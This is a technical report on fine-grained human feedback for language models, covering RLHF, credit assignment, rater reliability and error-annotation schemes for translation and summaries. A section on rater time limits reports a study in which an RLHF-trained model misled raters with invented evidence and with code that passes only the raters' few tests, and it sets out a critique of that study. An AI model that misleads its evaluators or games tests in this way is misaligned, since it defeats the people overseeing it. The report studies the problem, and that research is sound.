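# Fine-grained feedback on long outputs and trajectories

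## What is fine-grained feedback?

Fine-grained feedback is human judgement of a part of an output, of one kind of error in it, or of both at once. Holistic judgement instead gives one score, or one preference, for the whole output. For example, an examiner judges an essay holistically by writing 62 at the end, and gives fine-grained feedback by underlining the fourth sentence and writing "wrong century" beside it. The output may be a translation, a long answer from a language model (a program that generates text one short piece, or token, at a time), a chain of reasoning, or the behaviour of an agent (a program that takes many actions in a row, for example to play a game or control a simulated robot).

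People collect fine-grained feedback to evaluate systems, especially in machine translation, where they want to know which system translates better and where the other goes wrong. They also collect it to train systems, and the case for local judgement in training depends on how models learn from human judgement.

### How a model learns from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring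 answers more probable. In the basic version, no person reads these new answers, so the language model can't learn any preference that the reward model failed to learn from the comparisons.

The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the number that the reward model gives to answer A. The formula turns the difference between two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

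P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then reduces the pairwise loss, averaged over all the pairs that people have judged:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. Only the difference between the scores matters, and Lambert points out that adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 2 therefore means nothing on its own. The reward model has been trained to rank answers, which is a different skill from detecting that one of them contains a mistake.

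Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, called the policy, to maximise the expected reward, which is the average score over all the answers the policy might write, each weighted by its probability. Trainers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and too much optimisation against it exploits its flaws.

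In Lambert's account, RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. A newer part uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, such as the final answer to a maths problem. Like RLHF, this method usually gives one number for a whole output.

### One false sentence in ten

Suppose a user asks why people on Earth always see the same side of the Moon, and a language model answers in ten sentences. All are true and relevant except the seventh, which says that the Moon does not rotate. In fact, it rotates once per orbit, which is why the same side stays in view. A person who notices the mistake can report it in several ways.

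| Form of feedback | What the person records | What the learner still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 6 out of 10 | Which sentence cost the marks, and what was wrong with it |
| Preference | Another answer is better than this one | Which of the many differences between the two answers decided the matter |
| Sentence label | Sentence seven is bad, the other nine are fine | Which words are at fault, and why |
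| Typed span | "does not rotate": false statement, major error | What the sentence should have claimed instead |

If the person awarded one point per true sentence, the ten-sentence answer would get nine points, but the score wouldn't show which sentence was false. Real scores are less exact than that. A preference between two answers is also ambiguous, because the winner may leave out the false claim but may also be shorter or warmer in tone, and the pairwise loss uses only which answer won, not why. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) makes this lack of information its main criticism of holistic feedback on long texts.

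The damage shows in the arithmetic of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out how REINFORCE, an old algorithm that language-model researchers have revived, updates a model from one score:

update ≈ (R − b) × the sum, over all tokens, of the gradient of log π(token)

Here R is the score of the answer, b is a baseline such as the average score of the model's answers to that question, and π(token) is the probability the model gave each token when writing it. The factor R − b is the same for every token. If the Moon answer scores 0.4 and the baseline is 0.6, the factor is −0.2, and the update lowers the probability of all ten sentences, though nine are true. If the model usually does worse on this question and the baseline is 0.3, the factor is +0.1, and the update makes the model more likely to claim that the Moon does not rotate. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes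 a related effect in training with several rewards at once, where a penalty for one error spreads over the whole response and credit from the other rewards can outweigh it.

A model can still learn from a single score. Over many sampled answers, those with the false claim will on average score lower than those without it, and the undeserved rewards and penalties for true sentences tend to cancel out. But this takes more samples, and the number needed grows with the length of the output. Zhang's (2026) survey of this problem, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls equal treatment of all tokens a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. An easy maths solution is about 500 tokens long. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged about 23,000 on competition problems, and agents in one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In a run that long, a wrong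 move on the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound moves after it.

### Credit assignment and advantage

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output or episode caused its good or bad result. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and define it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. In their example, an agent's first move alone determines whether it reaches the reward, so the later moves don't contribute to a success even though they also precede it.

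The usual measure of an action's contribution is its advantage: the expected reward after taking that action, minus the average expected reward from the same situation. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) writes this as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where s is the situation and a is the action. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Suppose the expected final score is 0.7 after six sentences of the Moon answer, and 0.4 after the word "not" in sentence seven. The advantage of "not" is −0.3, so that token is to blame for the drop.

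With only one score at the end, an algorithm has to estimate these numbers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual algorithm for RLHF, trains an extra model to predict V at every token, though Zhang notes that researchers still debate how good those predictions are for language models. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* proposes running the finished response through the model twice, with and without the information that the checker used, and concentrating the credit on the tokens whose probabilities change most. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, counts 56 methods whose main purpose is to assign credit. Fine-grained feedback addresses the same problem by asking a person where the fault lies.

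However, a person's answer to that question does not completely settle credit. Zhang defines a unit's credit as the difference in average reward between keeping the unit and replacing it with an alternative at the same point, then continuing under the same conditions. A label such as "this sentence is false" or "this step is correct" does not measure that difference. A correct step in a proof may lead nowhere, and a wrong one may do no harm if a later step repairs it. Lambert makes the same distinction about labels on reasoning steps, which record whether the step is correct and need not record whether the solution is on the right path. In the Moon answer, the label and the credit agree because the user wanted true sentences, so the false one is a fault in itself. In a long calculation or an agent's run, they can differ.

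### Finer by place, finer by kind

Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways to make feedback finer. Density is how often a judgement is made, whether once per output, sentence, clause or token. Category is the kind of fault being judged, such as falsehood, irrelevance or incompleteness.

Feedback can identify the kind of fault, its location, or both. Scoring the Moon answer 4 for accuracy and 9 for relevance separates the kinds of fault but doesn't locate any of them. Marking sentence seven as bad locates a fault without identifying its kind. A typed span does both. Annotators choose the type from a list called an error typology, and they often grade the error's severity too.

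Separate categories also let trainers choose how much weight each quality gets, by using one reward model per category. With a single preference, an annotator who must choose between an accurate but rambling answer and a concise one with an error has to weigh accuracy against brevity, and trainers can't tell from the choice how much weight each received.

Some faults can't be located in a particular part of the text. If the Moon answer never mentions that the Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's rotation until it matched the orbit, every sentence in it may still be true, so there is no error to mark. For this reason, annotators for QA-FEEDBACK, Wu and colleagues' dataset of annotated long answers, mark false or irrelevant text where it occurs but judge completeness over the whole answer.

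### The forms it takes

The main form of fine-grained feedback on text is the marked span, where annotators highlight the faulty words and, depending on the scheme, label the error's type, severity or both. Translation evaluators have developed this practice the furthest, and Wu and colleagues adapted a version of it for training language models.

In reasoning tasks, annotators label each step of a worked solution, often a single line, as correct, incorrect or neutral. Developers can then train a process reward model on these labels to score solutions step by step.

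An agent's behaviour in a simulator has no sentences to mark, but people can compare short clips of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) show people two clips, each one to two seconds long, and ask which they prefer. They fit their reward model with the pairwise loss given above, except that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards the model predicts for each moment in it. The comparisons constrain only these sums, not the reward at each moment, so the credit assignment problem remains, but over a second or two of movement instead of an entire game.

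The fourth form is reward for single actions, in which a person watches the agent and rewards or punishes what it has just done. Researchers have disagreed about what this signal measures, even though it seems to show directly which action deserves the credit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), the early method TAMER treats the signal as the long-run value of the action, whereas the later COACH treats it as an advantage, a judgement of the action relative to how the agent currently behaves.

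Choosing among these forms involves a trade-off between how easy the feedback is to give and how easy it is to learn from. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that whole episodes give the person context and cover a lot of behaviour per judgement, but leave a credit assignment problem, while judgements of single steps are much easier to learn from but often tedious or impractical to give. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a laundry-folding robot, whose owner can mark each action as correct in an app, praise the way it folded one item, or remark that today's folding was better than last week's.

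The laundry remarks also differ in a way unrelated to how fine-grained they are. Praise for one fold is an absolute judgment because it judges the fold on its own, while "better than last week" is a comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that absolute judgments suit detailed feedback but have no reference point, so the person giving them has to keep them consistent. Labels on sentences and steps are usually absolute, while clips are usually compared in pairs.

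### Three meanings of "segment"

Different literatures use the word "segment" for different things. In translation evaluation, a segment is the unit that people translate and score, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Wu and colleagues use the word for a piece of generated text, such as a sentence or a clause, and the language model receives a reward at the end of each piece. Christiano and colleagues call a clip of behaviour a "trajectory segment". *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in a similar sense to Christiano and colleagues, but divides a whole episode into segments and gives a reward at the end of each.

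In this report, a segment is a unit of text with boundaries fixed in advance, which people label or score as one piece. The term covers both the translator's unit and the piece of generated text. A clip is a short stretch of behaviour that a person watches and judges, whatever the original paper calls it. A span is a stretch of text whose start and end the annotator chooses. For example, sentence seven of the Moon answer is a segment, and the words "does not rotate" inside it are a span.

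## How well do people judge a long output as a whole?

To give a long report a single score or compare it with another, a person has to read it, check its claims, weigh its faults against its merits and reach an overall verdict. They can make mistakes at any of these stages. Averaging several people's ratings cancels most of the random mistakes. But some mistakes push most raters in the same direction, and collecting more ratings then only makes a wrong result look more certain.

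### How much raters disagree

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had people rate 120 summaries for faithfulness, meaning whether the source document supports the summary's claims. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words, and the sources were science-fiction stories or biomedical papers. Three annotators rated each summary as a whole, on a scale of 1 to 100 for the stories and a five-point scale for the papers. Three others marked each clause of the same summary as supported or unsupported, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses.

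Annotators varied more in their whole-summary ratings than in their clause-based scores. On a common 100-point scale, the average standard deviation across annotators was 18.5 points against 6.8 for the story summaries, and 11.8 against 7.3 for the paper summaries. The difference was smaller, 11.7 against 9.3, on a set where the researchers had stopped the models from copying six-word phrases out of the source.

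Arithmetic explains part of this. In a summary of 20 clauses, one disputed clause moves the score by 5 points, while one step on a five-point scale moves it by at least 20. But the 1-to-100 scale doesn't have coarse steps, and the gap was widest there. A bigger worry is that different people worked in the two conditions, and those who rated whole story summaries had also helped create the dataset. Close agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since annotators can make the same mistake.

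Both methods put the summarisation systems in the same order. Overall ratings are less precise, but they probably give the right answer when an evaluator only wants to know which system is better on average over many summaries. The loss of precision is greater for someone who needs a reliable verdict on a single summary. Researchers had rarely checked how large this loss was. Krishna and colleagues found 44 papers in which people evaluated long summaries. Of these, 37 asked for a judgement of the whole summary, and only 12 reported how much the annotators agreed.

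### Raters miss errors

The simplest reason for a bad overall verdict is that the rater overlooks something. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) asked crowdworkers to check language models' answers for specific kinds of error, and told them to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts. The authors then checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of the answers that the models wrote in their ordinary style, and the authors reported them in 20.3%.

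These crowdworkers answered yes or no for each kind of error, which is finer than an overall score, but each answer covered the whole response. Checking sentence by sentence would have made it harder to skip the one with the mistake.

Local marking does not supply missing knowledge. A rater who believes that the Moon doesn't rotate will pass sentence seven of the Moon answer whether she scores all ten sentences at once or one at a time. Krishna and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested potential annotators for their clause task on summaries containing deliberate errors. Workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk classified 62% of the test items correctly, where guessing gives about 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience got 90%. Local marking directs a rater's attention, but recognising the error requires better raters or help, for instance from a critic.

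### Raters weigh faults differently

Two people can see the same faults and still prefer different answers. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields to compare pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. Each pair contained a popular human answer and either a less popular human answer or one from the language model GPT-3. The specialists had at least a bachelor's degree in the field, said they spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and wrote a paragraph to justify each choice.

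Lack of knowledge and haste should affect specialists less than crowd workers, but the specialists still often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history.

The paragraphs they wrote to justify their choices suggest why. One specialist preferred an account of baldness that covered hormones and environment to one that offered a single theory, and added that both had left out genetics. A reader who cared more about brevity could reasonably have chosen the other. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these justifications with 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using web pages. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, compared with 20 for the crowdworkers, and completeness decided their choice 12 times, compared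 with 6. Crowdworkers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail. The two groups judged answers to different questions, which may explain some of the contrast.

Hosking and colleagues tried to estimate directly how much each kind of error lowers people's overall scores. They had one group of crowdworkers score 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked, had another group mark the errors, and fit a regression to the results. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, while factual errors lowered them much less. The scorers may not have minded the factual errors, or they may not have noticed them, and we can't tell which from the scores.

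Local marking does help with this cause because the developer sets the weights, so annotators' different priorities no longer add noise to the labels. People can still dispute the weights. Marking can also change what raters care about. In the same study, people who had just gone through the error checklist gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than those of people who had never seen it.

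### Length and confidence sway raters

To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers and the researchers then looked for factual errors as before, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the authors marked one |
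|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the authors found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for false claims, but that can't explain why the crowdworkers marked more of them as wrong. The authors concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased, but they found eleven errors in the assertive answers for every one the crowdworkers found, which is hard to explain by a few doubtful cases. Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, but this is weaker evidence of bias because good answers may sound more confident.

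The evidence on length is more mixed. The raters in that study preferred longer answers until the answers began to repeat themselves. Xu and colleagues found that always picking the longer answer matched the specialists' choice 68% of the time, while the specialists agreed with each other about 80% of the time. On four sets of comparisons from earlier studies with non-expert raters, the same rule matched the raters' choice between 48% and 61% of the time. Preferring the longer answer is not always a mistake, since it may be more complete.

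Judging clause by clause keeps an answer's length from affecting each verdict, but length can still affect the combined score. If the score is the share of true sentences, adding ten harmless true sentences raises the Moon answer from 90% to 95%. The influence of confidence is harder to remove, because the false sentence itself is worded confidently. The crowdworkers missed errors in assertive answers even though factual errors were on their checklist. However, they were marking whole responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether sentence-level marking would have narrowed the gap.

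### Raters run out of time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied raters working under time limits. For question answering, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a model's argument for the answer it chose. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

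The researchers compared these verdicts with the right answers for outputs from a model before and after RLHF. The right answers came from readers without a time limit or from a full set of tests.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Incorrect outputs that raters approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
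| Questions; a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming; passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the model was trained, raters approved its outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, while correctness barely improved. The raters worked as hard as before, using the full three minutes on questions both times and spending slightly longer on the later programs. But the trained model's wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence, and its wrong programs could pass all of the few tests that a rater wrote. Even before training, the question-answering raters were wrong more than 40% of the time on a choice between two options. They had three minutes per question, and few people can read 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, in that time.

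*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, seriously challenges the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. They inspected the code and found that the training process had cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. After they fixed these faults in the setting with general chatbot preferences, and also switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

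They did not repeat the human ratings. The original study is therefore weak evidence about what normal RLHF does to a model, but still useful evidence about raters. People with three minutes approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with persuasive arguments, regardless of what had made the arguments persuasive.

Raters who mark individual parts of an output under the same time limit would have to rush those marks too. Several people could check one part each, but most of the annotators Krishna and colleagues questioned said they had to read the entire source document before they could judge any clause of the summary. Wen and colleagues suggest fine-grained feedback as a possible defence against misleading outputs, but did not test it.

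### The case for overall preferences

Despite these faults, training on overall preferences has produced useful models. Such preferences are the basis of RLHF and of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes both as standard tools. Preferences are also quick to give, and because they need no list of possible errors, a rater can respond to a quality that nobody thought to list.

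The same researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 Anthropic model, write documents at three levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers either picked the better of two documents or scored a document against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. The ranking from comparisons had a correlation of 0.908 with the intended order of quality, compared with 0.150 for the ranking from rubrics. Comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

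This is the best evidence against assuming that finer judgement is always better. However, the two methods differed in two ways. The rubric split quality into criteria, and it asked for a score on one document alone, while the other method let lawyers see two side by side. The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they grade one, so the advantage may come from comparing documents rather than from judging each as a whole.

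The researchers also produced the differences in quality by changing the model's instructions. Such differences may run through a whole document, where an overall reading can pick them up. One false clause in an otherwise excellent contract would be harder to catch with an overall preference. A single comparison was much less reliable than the ranking built from many. On a measure that scores each judgement separately, comparisons reached 0.669 and rubrics 0.542.

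### Do the older findings hold?

The 2023 and 2024 studies used models that are now old, and most of the outputs were much shorter than the reports that AI systems now write after searching the web. Newer studies suggest that the basic problems remain, but their evidence is less direct.

The same rater can still judge the same pair differently on another day. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how models use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, including 73.9% of those where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers kept only the stronger preferences for testing their models. The choice of rater or time limit doesn't explain this kind of inconsistency,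 which leaves overall preferences on close pairs not far above chance.

Longer answers still tend to be preferred. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers in clinical cases were systematically longer, and that preference conflicted with the scores for safety-critical qualities. This is stronger evidence about preferences as a signal than about why human readers choose as they do.

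People who collect judgements of long reports now build in precautions. Annotators in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) must read both reports in full before comparing them, and are told not to reward length, rich formatting or the number of citations for their own sake. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), five experts rank three reports by overall preference in one task. In another, they rank reports only after checking each one's relevance, coverage and citations, which separates general impressions from judgements made after inspection.

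These precautions address haste and first impressions, but not differences in raters' priorities. The query-specific rubrics protocol flags any batch of ratings with a kappa below 0.4 for review. The economists Xu and colleagues hired had a kappa of 0.40, which would have been just high enough to avoid review.

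## How are errors in a text marked, classified and weighted?

A marking scheme's designers, rather than its raters, choose what counts as one error, how much text to highlight, which types of error to distinguish and how many points to deduct for each error. Some of these choices are arbitrary, and a few can change which system scores higher.

### What counts as one error

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines an annotation as a start, an end, a category and, optionally, a reason. The hard part is deciding where the start and end should go. For example, the German sentence *Der Hund ist rausgerannt* means "The dog ran outside". If a system translates it as "The dog stayed inside", an annotator could mark "stayed inside" as one error, or mark "stayed" and "inside" as two errors, which would double the penalty.

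Many translation evaluators use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of translation errors developed in two EU research projects between 2012 and 2018. Users can trim or extend it. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted it for general translation and had professional translators mark errors in the output of ten systems, some of them human translators, in each of two language pairs. Under their guidelines, annotators mark errors as finely as possible, so two mistranslated words are two errors. If one stretch of text has several faults, the annotator marks only the most severe. If the faults are equally severe, the annotator marks the type listed first, and accuracy is listed before fluency. Annotators also read each segment in context, so they don't mark wording that looks odd alone but fits the document.

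*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) sets different rules for Scarecrow, its scheme for marking problems in machine-written news paragraphs. Annotators highlight the smallest span that contains the problem, down to a single word, because researchers can widen a span later but can't narrow it. Each span gets one type, but spans may overlap, so two faults in the same words produce two annotations, whereas the MQM guidelines would keep only the worse one. When a text repeats or contradicts itself, annotators also mark the earlier passage.

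Rules like these don't completely prevent double counting. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) give an example where a system chose the wrong German verb. The right verb also needed a different auxiliary, so the annotator marked one mistake in two places. Their scheme, ESA, is less strict about boundaries than Scarecrow. Annotators only need to highlight the rough area of the error, and can select single characters, which helps with languages such as Chinese and Japanese that don't put spaces between words.

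### Errors with no text to highlight

When a translation leaves something out, Freitag and colleagues have annotators highlight the untranslated words in the source text. Kocmi and colleagues wanted a scheme that would also work for audio and video, so they have annotators mark errors only in the translation. For omissions, they add a [MISSING] tag that annotators can mark as a minor or major error, though it doesn't identify what was left out.

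Both solutions rely on a source text that determines what the translation should contain. An open question has no such source, and a summary is supposed to leave things out. Schemes for answers and summaries usually have no error type for missing content, so a system can reduce its error count by writing less.

Some researchers measure content separately from errors. In the human evaluation for *FRSUM* (2022), a study of more faithful summarisation, annotators marked the factual errors in two summaries and then judged which was more informative. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) used language models to find errors in texts generated from weather data, game statistics and other records, and also checked how much of the data each text covered. One training set gave competitive error counts in some of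 the simpler domains but much lower coverage, which an error score alone would not have shown.

### Four lists of error types

The MQM list that Freitag and colleagues used has five main groups. Accuracy errors change, add or drop meaning. Fluency errors include mistakes in grammar, spelling and punctuation. Terminology errors are unsuitable or inconsistent terms, style errors are awkward wording, and locale errors are wrong formats for items such as dates, currencies and names. Annotators can also label a segment "non-translation" if it is so garbled that they can't separate its errors.

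Dou and colleagues had models continue a news story from its first sentence, so there was no source text to check the output against. They refined their list in pilot rounds where crowdworkers marked problems without fixed labels, and ended up with ten types. Five concern language: grammar, straying from the prompt, repetition, self-contradiction and incoherence. Three are factual: bad maths, violations of common sense, and claims that the reader knows to be false. The last two, jargon and claims that the reader would have to look up, are not errors. Annotators don't look the claims up, so a mark shows only that they couldn't tell whether the claim was true. Human-written paragraphs received the most marks of these two kinds, so including those marks in an error total would count against the human writers.

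*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) classifies only factual errors in summaries, using seven types based on where in the meaning a claim goes wrong. Suppose an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary could say that the regulator rejected it (a relation error), that it approved a COVID-19 vaccine (an entity error) or that the approval came in 2014 (a circumstance error). Two more types cover unclear references and false links between statements, such as events in the wrong order. Another covers claims that the article doesn't contain, even if they are true, and the last covers grammar so bad that the sentence loses its meaning. Annotators label whole sentences, and one sentence can have several types of error.

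A text can avoid all these errors and still be bad. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", the popular word for low-quality AI text. They grouped the answers into seven codes. Density and relevance concern the text's usefulness, factuality and bias its information, and structure, coherence and tone its style. Professional copy-editors then highlighted words and attached one or more codes to them. In one news article, all three annotators marked a passage on surgery in the Roman Empire as irrelevant, which doesn't imply that it is false.

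The same mistake can get a different label in each scheme. The table applies the four schemes to the false sentence in the Moon answer.

| Scheme | What annotators mark | Severity levels | Likely label for "the Moon does not rotate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM, as Freitag and colleagues adapted it | Spans, one type each | Major, minor, neutral | Mistranslation if the source says that it rotates; a source error, with no penalty, if the source makes the same mistake |
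| Scarecrow | Spans, one type each, overlaps allowed | Three | Factual error if the annotator knows that it is false; otherwise a claim to look up |
| FRANK | Sentences, several types allowed | None | Relation error if the article says that it rotates; out-of-article error if the article doesn't mention rotation |
| Slop taxonomy | Spans, several codes allowed | None | Factuality |

### From marks to a score

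Evaluators have to turn the marks into numbers to rank systems. In Freitag and colleagues' scheme, a major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. The reader would notice a minor error but not be misled by it. Neutral marks record the annotator's preferences. Marks add points, so a lower score is better.

| Mark | Points |
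|---|---|
| Non-translation (the whole segment is garbled) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error, except punctuation | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe if there are more, so the worst possible score is 25. If an annotator marks one major error, two minor errors and one minor punctuation error, the segment scores 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1. A segment's final score is the average of its three annotators' scores, and a system's score is the average over all segments.

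The MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error and 100 for a critical one. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because its meaning depends on what the translation is for. To set the weight of a major error, they kept minor errors at 1, tried values from 1 to 10, and tested each by resampling, which means drawing many random samples from the data already collected and repeating the calculation on each. If the ranking of the systems keeps changing between samples, it depends heavily on which segments were included. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

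These two aims probably conflict because major errors can be rare. They made up only 12% of the errors in the English–German data, so a very high weight would make the ranking depend on a small number of errors. With a weight near 1, a serious mistranslation would lower a score little more than a clumsy phrase would, and systems that differ in serious errors would get similar scores.

The weight can decide the winner. Here are two invented systems, each scored on 100 segments:

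| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors | 20 | 10 |
| Minor errors | 60 | 120 |
| Average score if a major error costs 5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Average score if a major error costs 10 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

A wins if a major error weighs 5 times as much as a minor one, and B wins if it weighs 10 times as much. They tie at 6, because A's ten extra major errors then add the same penalty as B's sixty extra minor ones. Similarly, in a comparison of two real English–German systems, eTranslation narrowly beat Tencent's system overall, 2.33 to 2.35 (lower is better), but lost 1.18 to 1.15 when only major errors counted.

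The small weight for minor punctuation errors also affects the ranking of systems. Punctuation errors made up a fifth of all the English–German errors, and nearly all were minor, such as the wrong style of quotation mark. The best machine system in that language pair, Tohoku-AIP-NTT, had about five times as many punctuation points as the second-best, OPPO. If minor punctuation errors counted as 1 point instead of 0.1, Tohoku's score would rise from 2.02 to about 2.6 and OPPO's from 2.25 to about 2.4, which would reverse their order. The researchers chose 0.1 because such errors don't change the meaning and software can easily correct them.

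Resampling tests whether a ranking is stable, but not whether readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one. Kocmi and colleagues came closer to testing this, because their annotators marked the errors in a segment and then gave it an overall score from 0 to 100. Weights of 1 for minor errors and 4.8 for major errors matched those scores best, close to 1 and 5. But the test covered only English–German translation, and the annotators could see the errors they had marked when they gave their scores.

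Shaib and colleagues fitted a regression to see which codes predicted an annotator's overall verdict that a text was slop, rather than setting weights in advance. Style and usefulness mattered more in news articles, while factual and structural problems mattered more in short answers to questions, which suggests that one set of weights won't suit every kind of text. But these estimates are shaky because the annotators barely agreed on the verdict.

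### What adding up the errors assumes

Adding up weights assumes that the penalty for each error doesn't depend on the others. But the two marks for one wrong German verb penalize a single mistake twice. Errors can also make each other worse. Five slightly wrong words in one sentence may make it incomprehensible, but the penalty is the same 5 points as for five minor errors scattered through an otherwise clear paragraph.

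The sum also grows with length. Kocmi and colleagues point out that if a translation with two major errors loses 10 points, the same translation repeated twice loses 20, though its quality hasn't changed. Doubling the 7.1-point segment and its errors likewise gives 14.2. The doubled segment has two major, four minor and two minor punctuation errors, and the five-error limit only lowers its score to 13, because the annotator keeps the two major errors and three of the minor ones. If the evaluator treats the two halves as separate segments, their average is still 7.1, so the score depends on where the segment boundaries fall. The limit also hides differences between very bad segments, since segments with six and twelve major errors both score 25.

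Some scores don't grow with the length of the text. Pagnoni and colleagues average their judgements over sentences, so doubling a summary's length doesn't in itself change the score, but a sentence with three errors counts the same as a sentence with one. Dou and colleagues measure the share of the text that the marked spans cover, which gives long errors more weight than short ones. When they counted spans instead, the models ranked differently for repetition, self-contradiction and jargon. Freitag and colleagues ignore span length because they think it adds little once the annotator has recorded the error's type and severity.

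Dividing the error count by text length isn't clearly better than using the raw count. In the ESA data, the raw number of major errors had a correlation of −0.52 with the annotators' overall scores, compared with −0.37 for the number adjusted for length. Annotators seem to respond partly to the number of serious errors, not just to their density. Kocmi and colleagues avoid choosing a formula by using the annotator's overall score as the main result.

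### Detailed types or severity alone?

ESA annotators record severity but not type, which makes the task quicker and lets people without MQM training do it. They can also mark problems that don't fit any predefined category. Kocmi and colleagues accept that developers lose the breakdown of error types, but argue that someone can classify the marked spans later if necessary.

Dropping error types also removes the special weights that depend on them. Without a punctuation category, the 7.1-point segment scores 8, because the punctuation error now counts as an ordinary minor error. An annotator who gives an overall score can still ignore the punctuation error.

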